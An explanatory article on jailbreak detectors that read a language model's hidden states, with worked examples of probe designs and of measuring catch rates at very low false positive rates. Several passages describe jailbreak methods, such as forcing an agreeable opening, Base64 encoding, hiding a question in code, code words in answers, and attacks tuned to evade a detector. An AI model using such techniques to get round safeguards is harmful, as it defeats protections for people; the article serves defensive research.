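# Detecting jailbreaks from a model's hidden states at very low false positive rates

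## Background: jailbreaks, hidden states and two kinds of error

A hidden-state detector is a safeguard for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As the model processes a request, it computes many intermediate numbers, called hidden states or activations. The detector uses some of these numbers to score how harmful the request or conversation looks, and flags it if the score is too high. The provider can then refuse, stop an answer halfway or pass the case to a slower check. These detectors are mainly used against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its safety training or safeguards should prevent. Very few chatbot users attempt jailbreaks, so a detector that also flags many harmless requests is hard to deploy, even if it catches most attacks.

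### Why safety training leaves gaps

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by sending a modified version of it, and offers two explanations for why this works.

One is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for predicting text well, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. In a "prefix injection" attack, the attacker instructs the model to begin its answer with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Once the answer begins with agreement, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation, and the model goes on to produce the harmful content. When the researchers replaced the agreement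 with "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model first learns from text that is far larger and more varied than the examples in its safety training. Large models can follow instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but their safety training probably contained no such instructions. Attacks based on these two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including every prompt in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests.

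Those models are long out of date, but the explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it to compound attacks, on the hypothesis that a model can resist techniques one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them. Recent models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four flagship models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), using jailbreaks assembled mostly from publicly known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. An experienced tester composed 500 jailbreaks, of which 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

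The clean results do not show that training alone is enough. The test covered whole products, including any safeguards the companies had added, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best two to more than a year of work on layered defences. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, although for some kinds of request the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) start from the position that current methods of training a model to refuse are not robust enough, and turn to monitoring instead.

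### From tokens to hidden states to an answer

What there is to monitor depends on how a model computes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps for the design that nearly all current chatbots share. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, that is, a list of numbers that stands for the token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer makes two additions to each vector. An attention block gathers information from the token's own vector and those of the tokens before it, giving some more weight than others, and adds the result. A feed-forward block, a small network that works on one token at a time, computes a further update from the new vector and adds that too. In outline:

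*hidden state at layer n = hidden state at layer n − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update*

A hidden state is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the new token. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

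*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a Llama-type model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. In such a model, a prompt of 500 tokens produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. Each token's hidden states can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden states can therefore draw on the whole prompt, and a detector that used an early token would miss anything the user wrote after it. The model also produces hidden states for each token of its answer, so a detector can keep scoring while the model writes.

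Research on directions in hidden states suggests why these states might reveal a jailbreak that has already got past the model's training. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers of a hidden state, and each state can lie more or less far along it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues distinguished a direction for refusal from one for harmfulness. According to *Minionese* (2026), which summarises both results, a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the hidden states still represent the request as harmful.

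*HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five families of models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the two directions diverge most in the late layers. The paper's hypothesis is that certain successful jailbreaks push the hidden states to where the refusal signal is weak, whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a detector could flag a request that the model answers, as long as the harm signal remains. The hypothesis covers only certain jailbreaks, however, and some attacks may weaken the harm signal too.

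### Where a developer can place a safeguard

Hidden states are one of several places to look for signs of a jailbreak. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak safeguards, sorts them by whether they act before the model processes the prompt, during processing or after it has answered. Most of those that act before or after are text classifiers, separate models with no access to the hidden states of the model they guard.

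A text classifier on the prompt can stop a request before the main model runs. Attackers have evaded such classifiers by scattering a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking piece of computer code and telling the model to reassemble it. An output filter reads only the answer, so it does not depend on how the attacker phrased the question, but it has to wait for text to appear, and the answer may be disguised. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer alone looks like it is about cooking. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which explains the code words. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Timm and colleagues advise developers to monitor this text as well, which a text classifier can do.

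A hidden-state detector can examine the prompt, the answer as the model generates it, or both. It needs access to the model's internals, so in practice only whoever runs the model can use one. A firm that builds a product on another company's model, and reaches it only over the internet, can add text classifiers but normally cannot install a hidden-state detector. For those with access, the appeal is partly the low cost. The guarded model computes its hidden states anyway, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so the only extra expense is a small classifier trained on them, known as a probe. Having a second language model of similar ability check every exchange could double the cost.

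Wherever the safeguard is placed, an attack succeeds only if it gets past both the safeguard and the model's own training. A jailbreak that a detector misses does no harm if the model refuses it. The share of attacks that a detector flags therefore differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer despite the defence. Neither can be calculated from the other without more information about the model.

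### Monitoring hidden states and changing them

Some defences act on hidden states without detecting jailbreaks. Steering, for instance, adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs, which can make refusal more likely. This changes how the model handles every request to which steering is applied. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds much the same trade-off when steering along any of them. As the model refuses more of the requests it should refuse, it also refuses more of those it should answer.

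Circuit breakers use retraining to permanently change how a model represents harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrained models on harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, the training pushed the hidden states away from those of the original model until the two were at right angles, which tends to disrupt a harmful answer partway through. On harmless text, it kept the hidden states close to the original ones. The retrained model has no score or threshold and raises no flag. Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify circuit breaking as a method that analyses internal states, and describe it as interrupting the model when harmful states are detected. The classification is understandable, since both approaches assume that harmful processing produces different hidden states, but it groups a retrained model with methods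 that leave the model unchanged.

Zou and colleagues distinguish "representation control", which includes their circuit breakers, from "representation reading", which they tested with probes. They trained the probes on the same data as the circuit breakers and halted the answer as soon as a probe flagged any token. They set the threshold so that the model with a probe refused about as many ordinary requests as the model with circuit breakers. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average attack success rate over five test settings was 80.6% with refusal training alone. It fell to 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe, and 11.2% with circuit breakers. The order was the same on Llama-3-8B. The comparison probably makes the probes look better than they are, because the attackers did not know about them or optimise against them. All three defences also refused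 a good many ordinary requests. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, the Mistral models with these defences refused between 3.4% and 3.6% of requests, against 2.0% for the model with refusal training alone.

### Score, threshold and the two errors

A detector gives each request a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests it flags. A miss is an attack that it doesn't flag. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks it flags, so the share it misses is 1 − TPR.

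Suppose that a developer tries an imaginary detector, with scores from 0 to 1, on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | FPR | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | TPR | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1% | 40 | 40% | 60 |

The detector is the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 flags 49 fewer harmless users but misses 50 more attacks. Lowering it does the reverse. It is true that this detector "catches 90% of attacks", but that figure means little without the FPR at which it holds, which is 5%.

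Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless request. Guessing would give 0.5, and 1 means that every attack outscores every harmless request. The trial above allows 100,000 pairings of one harmful with one harmless request. The harmful one scores higher in about 94% of them, counting a pair as half when both scores fall between the same two thresholds, so the AUROC is about 0.94. Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses 60 attacks in 100 in the bottom row. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) also found real detectors that had a high AUROC but a low TPR on particular families of jailbreak.

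Which row matters depends on who uses the system. When nearly all traffic is harmless, even a modest FPR leads to many wrongful refusals. At an FPR of 5%, the system wrongly refuses 50,000 of every million harmless requests. The people most at risk of a wrongful refusal also tend to have good reasons for asking. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests about cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable questions from people who defend computer systems.

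Anthropic's choice of threshold indicates how low a false positive rate a provider may want. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers for detecting requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with thresholds set so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. That percentage is a share of all conversations, harmful and harmless, but it approximates the false positive rate if hardly anyone in WildChat was seeking such help, which seems safe to assume.

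The bottom row of the table corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an evaluation that stops at 5% or 1% doesn't measure performance at that rate. For hidden-state detectors, we therefore need to find out how to measure the share of attacks they still catch at 0.1%, how they compare with text classifiers held to the same standard, and where they fail, especially when an attacker knows about the detector and designs the jailbreak to evade it.

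## How a detector turns hidden states into a score

A prompt can produce thousands of hidden-state vectors. A detector has to select some of them and combine them into a single score to compare with a threshold. Developers can train a probe on labelled examples, measure how closely the hidden states align with a known direction, or measure how far they lie from those of ordinary prompts. The choice of method affects which attacks raise the score, how much data the developer needs, and whether the detector can monitor an answer as the model generates it.

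### Trained probes

The simplest probe multiplies every number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

*s = w · h + b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is the constant. The weights define a direction, and the score rises as the hidden state lies further along it. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that examples labelled harmful score high and those labelled harmless score low. Many probes then apply the sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 4 into 0.98. The sigmoid keeps the cases in the same order, so any threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

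The developer also has to choose a layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. The probes had a broader target than jailbreaks, namely any conversation in which a model's answer might lead to serious harm. When the researchers compared layers, accuracy on held-out training examples rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, which had scored best in an earlier run of the same test. Kramár and colleagues also use a layer from the middle of the model they study, Gemini.

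Choosing the tokens is harder. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, the probe that used the last token of the prompt did consistently badly, even though only that token's hidden states can draw on the whole text. This is probably because they mainly serve to predict the next word and may not retain everything that a probe needs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information. They then applied the probe to the last token of the question, where the model should have gathered the evidence for an answer. However, this requires the model to process the extra words for every request.

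Most probes instead score every token and combine the scores, and there are several rules for doing so. The mean gives every token the same weight:

*S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n*

An exponential moving average favours recent tokens. It mixes each new score into a running average, and the detector keeps the highest value that the average reaches:

*eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁, with e₀ = 0*

*S = the largest of e₁, …, eₙ*

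Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the newest token has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. They trained this probe on means, which requires only one vector per prompt, and switched to the moving average when they used the probe.

With attention weighting, the probe learns which tokens to count. One trained list of weights, *q*, sets the importance of each token, and another, *v*, gives its score:

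*S = Σ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)*

The shares *aₜ* always add up to 1. The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of *k* consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

*S = the largest of (sₜ + sₜ₊₁ + … + sₜ₊ₖ₋₁) / k*

With a window of a single token, this becomes the plain maximum. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40.

The rules differ most when a short harmful passage sits in a long harmless text. In the table's example, the harmful passage has 20 tokens that score +3 each, and all the other tokens in the text score −2. The detector flags any text with a combined score above 0. The last column shows a harmless text with one stray word in the middle that scores +5, as "bomb" might in a recipe for a bomb-shaped cake. We assume that attention weighting gives each harmful token, and the stray word, about 55 times the weight of an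 ordinary token, and we use a rolling window of 10 tokens.

| Rule | Passage in 40 tokens | Passage in 500 tokens | Passage in 10,000 tokens | Harmless text of 10,000 tokens with a stray word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.50 | −1.80 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Attention weighting | +2.91 | +1.47 | −1.51 | −1.96 |
| Plain maximum | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 | +5.00 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 | +1.50 |
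| Maximum of rolling means | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 | −1.30 |

The mean already misses the harmful passage at 500 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it scores the harmful and harmless texts almost identically, so moving the threshold would hardly help. Attention weighting detects the passage at 500 tokens, but at 10,000 the 9,980 ordinary tokens outweigh the 20 important ones, even though each important token gets 55 times the weight of an ordinary one. The plain maximum always detects the passage, but it gives the harmless text an even higher score. The moving average can separate the two long texts if the developer raises the threshold above 1.5, and the rolling window separates them without a change to the threshold.

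Tests on Gemini fit this arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues found that mean and attention probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks placed in very long ones, whereas rules that end in a maximum missed few. But some of the probes that use a maximum raised many false alarms on long prompts, since every additional token of harmless text is another chance of a high score. The probe that the researchers selected combines two of the rules by computing attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest. An ordinary attention probe can also learn to handle long texts if its training includes them, but including them made training 22 times as expensive.

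A probe's accuracy depends on its design and, to a lesser extent, on the random numbers from which training starts. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times to account for this randomness. The typical run had an error of 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for a linear probe with a mean, on a measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Picking the best of the 100 runs typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

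No rule is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention weighting and the mean were among the best, and that rules based on a maximum generally did worse. Their texts were at most 4,000 tokens long. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, whereas a maximum suits harm concentrated in one passage.

### A probe that runs while the model writes

The probes of Kramár and colleagues and of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examine only the prompt. Anthropic's later *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a streaming probe, which produces a new score with every token of the exchange. Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent chemistry question, but one moves on to making a nerve agent and is labeled harmful, while the other stays with homework and is labeled harmless.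 If training applies each label to every token, the probe gets contradictory labels for the identical openings, and the best compromise is to give them a 0.5 probability of being harmful, which makes a harmless opening look borderline.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways to deal with such problems. Their probe computes a score *sₜ* for each token from the hidden states of all layers, joined into one long vector. Smoothing then replaces this score with the average over the token and the 15 before it:

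*mₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16*

This makes it much harder for a single odd token to trigger a flag. The other change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The new loss gives most weight to the positions that the probe currently scores as most harmful:

*loss = Σ wₜ × error(label, σ(mₜ)), where wₜ = exp(mₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ / τ)*

The error at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label, which is the standard error for yes-or-no predictions. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights are concentrated on high scores.

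If a harmful exchange opens with 100 harmless positions that score −4, and the next 100, where the harm appears, score +4, the probe is scoring it as a developer would want. With equal weights, however, the loss is about 2.0, nearly all from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With the new weights, a position at +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one at −4. The loss falls to 0.02, so there is almost nothing to correct and the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless.

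The weighting makes training stricter on harmless exchanges. If 20 of 200 positions wrongly score +4 and the rest score −4, the loss is about 4.0, compared with 0.4 under equal weights. This is intentional, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer when the detector is in use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues didn't weight positions by the size of the score regardless of its sign, because that would heavily penalize a confident "harmless" score before the harm begins, which was the original problem. After training, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

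The researchers tested these choices with ablations, experiments that remove or vary one component at a time. They trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it.

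Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most. The best probe used all layers and had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Probes that used fewer layers were consistently worse, which counts against the common practice of choosing one layer from the middle, at least for this model. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Two alternative losses based on the highest score so far also did worse, possibly because they correct the probe only at the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult.

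All of these results come from one model, one subject area and a fixed collection of attacks, so they are better evidence of how the designs compare than of how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Similarity to a direction

A developer who already has a direction that represents refusal or harmfulness can score a prompt without training a probe. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

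*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) build their direction from tokens typical of a refusal. Their method is mainly for models that accept images as well as text, but it also works on text alone. They start by listing refusal tokens, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", from a model's replies to harmful requests. They then convert the last prompt token's hidden state at each layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer, and add any new refusal tokens among the top five to the list. The resulting refusal vector has a 1 for each vocabulary token on the list and a 0 for every other token.

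For a new prompt, HiddenDetect makes the same conversion at each layer and computes the cosine similarity between the vocabulary scores and the refusal vector. It uses a limited range of layers, chosen with a few safe and unsafe prompts. The range runs from the first to the last layer at which the gap between the two sets is wider than at the final layer. Its score is the area under the curve of similarities across this range.

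HiddenDetect thus measures how close the model is to refusing, which can differ from how harmful the request is. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks produced a weaker refusal signal than direct requests, and that the signal peaked in later layers. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. Some of the most effective jailbreaks may therefore raise the score least.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, use two directions. Their "toxic concept" is what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and their "jailbreak concept" is what distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. To find the toxic direction, they pair harmful and harmless prompts at random and subtract the last-token hidden states in each pair. They then use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to extract the single direction that accounts for most of the differences.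 They find the jailbreak direction in the same way, from pairs of jailbreaks and harmful prompts. Each concept has its own layer, the one at which the two groups of prompts are least alike. For a new prompt with hidden state *h* at the relevant layer, the scores are:

*toxic score = cos(h − average harmless state, toxic direction)*

*jailbreak score = cos(h − average harmful state, jailbreak direction)*

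JBShield flags the prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both reach their thresholds. A plain request for bomb-making instructions should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model to refuse. An innocent role-playing prompt might have the reverse. Requiring both scores to be high protects harmless users, but it also means an attacker has to lower only one of them.

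In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction often mapped to the words "caution" and "warning". The words for the jailbreak direction varied with the attack, including "sure" for several families, "character" and "persona" for one based on role-play, and "decode" for Base64. JBShield therefore needs examples of each attack family, and some families require more than others. With ten examples of each type of prompt, its accuracy was 99% on Base64 but only 55% on PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. With 30, accuracy on PAIR rose to 84%. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the method implicitly assumes the defender knows which family an incoming attack belongs to.

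Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also choose JBShield's thresholds to maximise the TPR minus the FPR on their calibration data, so a percentage point of either counts equally. This is a different aim from a very low FPR. For the imaginary detector in the table of thresholds above, the rule gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a difference of 85 points, rather than the strict setting's 40% and 0.1%. A provider with mostly harmless traffic would need another rule for setting both thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds could give the same FPR.

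### Distance from ordinary prompts

Another approach is to describe what ordinary prompts look like inside the model and flag whatever differs from them. This doesn't require any examples of jailbreaks. The measure of difference is often the Mahalanobis distance:

*d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )*

Here *x* is the new case, written as a list of numbers, and μ is the average of the ordinary cases. Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. For several numbers, it also depends on their correlations. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis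 distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because ordinary cases fall near (2, 2) far more often than near (2, −2).

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with almost 17 million entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred prompts. Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), therefore reduces each prompt to 15 numbers. In Llama-3-8B, it takes the hidden states of the last five prompt tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32. It then computes the cosine similarity between each hidden state and that layer's refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. The 15 similarities form the prompt's fingerprint.

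Derya and Sunar calculate an average fingerprint and a covariance matrix from 100 harmless prompts, and another pair from 100 harmful ones. RTV's score is the smaller of the two distances:

*S = min(distance to harmless prompts, distance to harmful prompts)*

A prompt scores high only if it resembles neither group. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks they had optimised to get past JBShield. On average, the similarities were mostly positive for harmless prompts, clearly negative for harmful ones, and close to zero for the jailbreaks. The median score was 7.1 for the jailbreaks and 2.7 for each of the other two groups. RTV treats plain harmful requests as ordinary, so, like JBShield, it leaves the model to handle them. A jailbreak whose hidden states resemble those of a harmless prompt can also get through, and RTV missed many PAIR attacks, which read like natural requests.

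*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, MTK, that uses ranks instead of distances. MTK compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. A quarter of the harmless ones contain words that might look alarming. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their last-token hidden states are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless prompts.

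If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average position is 5.5, the lowest possible. If 40 malicious prompts come first and ten harmless ones follow, the average is 45.5. Repeating this at every layer gives a trajectory with one number per layer. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, harmless prompts stayed close to harmless references throughout. Jailbreaks made with the AutoDAN method tended to resemble malicious prompts in the middle layers and then moved towards the harmless ones.

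MTK scores the trajectory with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a set of cases at random values. An unusual case ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. MTK fits the forest only on harmless trajectories, so a plain harmful request should score as abnormal, although RTV would treat it as ordinary. For a target FPR of 5%, the threshold is the score that 95% of the harmless reference trajectories do not exceed.

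### GradSafe and gradients

Comparisons of hidden-state detectors often include *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), but it computes its score from gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) would affect a loss. GradSafe attaches the reply "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient of the model's loss for that reply. Xie, Fang and colleagues observed that unsafe prompts produce similar gradients in certain rows and columns of the parameter matrices, whereas safe prompts do not.

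Xie and colleagues find these rows and columns with only two safe and two unsafe prompts. In Llama-2-7B, they keep about 200,000 of 2.5 million. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and those of the unsafe examples over these rows and columns. A model normally computes gradients only during training, so GradSafe needs an extra backward pass for every prompt, which uses up part of the compute that hidden-state detectors save.

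### What data a detector needs and when it can give a score

The methods differ enormously in the number of examples that their developers used.

| Detector | Harmless examples | Harmful examples | Jailbreaks needed | Follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | About 35,000 | About 35,000 | Included in the training data | No |
| Anthropic's streaming probe | Large set of labelled exchanges | Large set of labelled exchanges | Included in the training data | Yes |
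| HiddenDetect | A few | A few | Disputed | No |
| JBShield | 30 | 30 | 30 from each attack family | No |
| RTV | 100 | 100 | None | No |
| MTK | 800 | 800 | None | No |
| GradSafe | 2 | 2 | Disputed | No |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list HiddenDetect and GradSafe among the methods that rely on jailbreaks as training data, but the original papers mostly refer to unsafe prompts. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably.

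A language model can write a probe's training data, which makes a large training set easier to obtain. Claude models generated all 70,000 prompts for Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, following a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Training on these prompts lets a probe learn the boundaries of one forbidden subject, which a general refusal direction doesn't contain. Adding a little real data also helps. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would operate improved its performance.

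Every detector in the table except the streaming probe can give its score once the model has processed the prompt, before the answer begins, so the provider can refuse without releasing any of the answer. But these detectors can use only the information the model has extracted from the prompt by then. If the question is scattered through computer code, for example, the model may put it together only as it writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attacks of this type often become detectable after the answer has begun. A streaming probe may catch them then, although the user may already have seen part of the answer.

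## What the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate says

The detectors described so far give scores on different scales. A probe may return a number between 0 and 1, while RTV returns a distance with no upper limit, so a threshold of 0.5 is strict for one detector and meaningless for another. A fair comparison sets each detector's threshold separately so that they all have the same false positive rate, then counts how many attacks each one catches.

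### Setting the threshold from harmless scores

The procedure starts with a target FPR, usually written α, and a calibration set of harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues define the threshold as the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores, which is the value that a share 1 − α of those scores do not exceed:

*τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the calibration set*

*TPR at FPR α = (attacks that score above τ) / (all attacks)*

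Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmless examples and a target FPR of 0.1%. The developer sorts their scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the eleventh score, so that ten harmless examples score above it. If 210 of 500 attacks also score above it, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 42%.

Only the order of the scores matters, so applying a sigmoid doesn't change the result. Unlike in JBShield, the attacks aren't used to set the threshold. The threshold is guaranteed to meet the target FPR exactly only on the calibration set. On other harmless data the FPR can differ, both by chance and because people's requests change.

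Some classifiers have no adjustable threshold. Kramár and colleagues, for example, asked Gemini models a yes-or-no question about whether a prompt was a cyberattack request. Rewording the question changed how often the models output yes, but none of eight alternative wordings reduced both false positives and false negatives. The fair way to compare a probe with such a classifier is to set the probe's threshold so that its FPR matches the classifier's.

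### Why AUROC is no substitute

Computer security researchers have long judged detectors at low false positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for doing the same in privacy research. The paper studied methods for telling whether an example was in a model's training data (a "member"). One simple method guesses that an example is a member if the model's loss on it is low. On equal numbers of members and non-members, this method was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members.

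Carlini and colleagues raised the same objection to AUROC. AUROC is the probability that an attack outscores a harmless case, and it is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR from 0 to 100%. More than half of that area normally comes from false positive rates above 50%, where no one would run a detector. False positive rates below 0.1% cover a strip only 0.001 wide, so two detectors whose curves agree everywhere else can differ by at most 0.001 in AUROC, even if one catches every attack in that strip and the other catches none.

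Normal distributions show how large the gap can be. Let the harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attack scores a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of methods for medical tests, gives the formula for the AUROC, which in this case becomes:

*AUROC = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )*

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The TPR follows from the position of the threshold:

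*TPR = 1 − Φ( (τ − μ) / σ )*

The threshold τ is 2.33 for an FPR of 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. All three detectors in the table have an AUROC of 0.95.

| Standard deviation of attack scores | Mean of attack scores | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 65% | 16% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
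| 2 | 3.68 | 85% | 75% | 62% | 49% |

In the top row, the attacks cluster around a score higher than that of most harmless requests but below the strict thresholds. In the bottom row, the attack scores are spread out, and many are far above any harmless score. A developer who knew only the AUROC couldn't tell a detector that catches 62% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% from one that catches fewer than 1%.

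Real scores seldom follow normal distributions, a point also made in the review of medical tests, and the TPR can be lower than the middle row suggests. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of jailbreaks but a TPR of 11% at an FPR of 5%. Normal scores with equal spread and the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 72% at that FPR.

A detector that has the higher AUROC and catches more attacks at an FPR of 5% can also catch far fewer at 1%. On Llama-3-8B, with results averaged over twelve attack families, MTK had an AUROC of 0.962 and a linear probe 0.938. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds for an FPR of 5%, MTK caught 74% of attacks and the probe 68%. At 1%, MTK caught 17% and the probe 42%.

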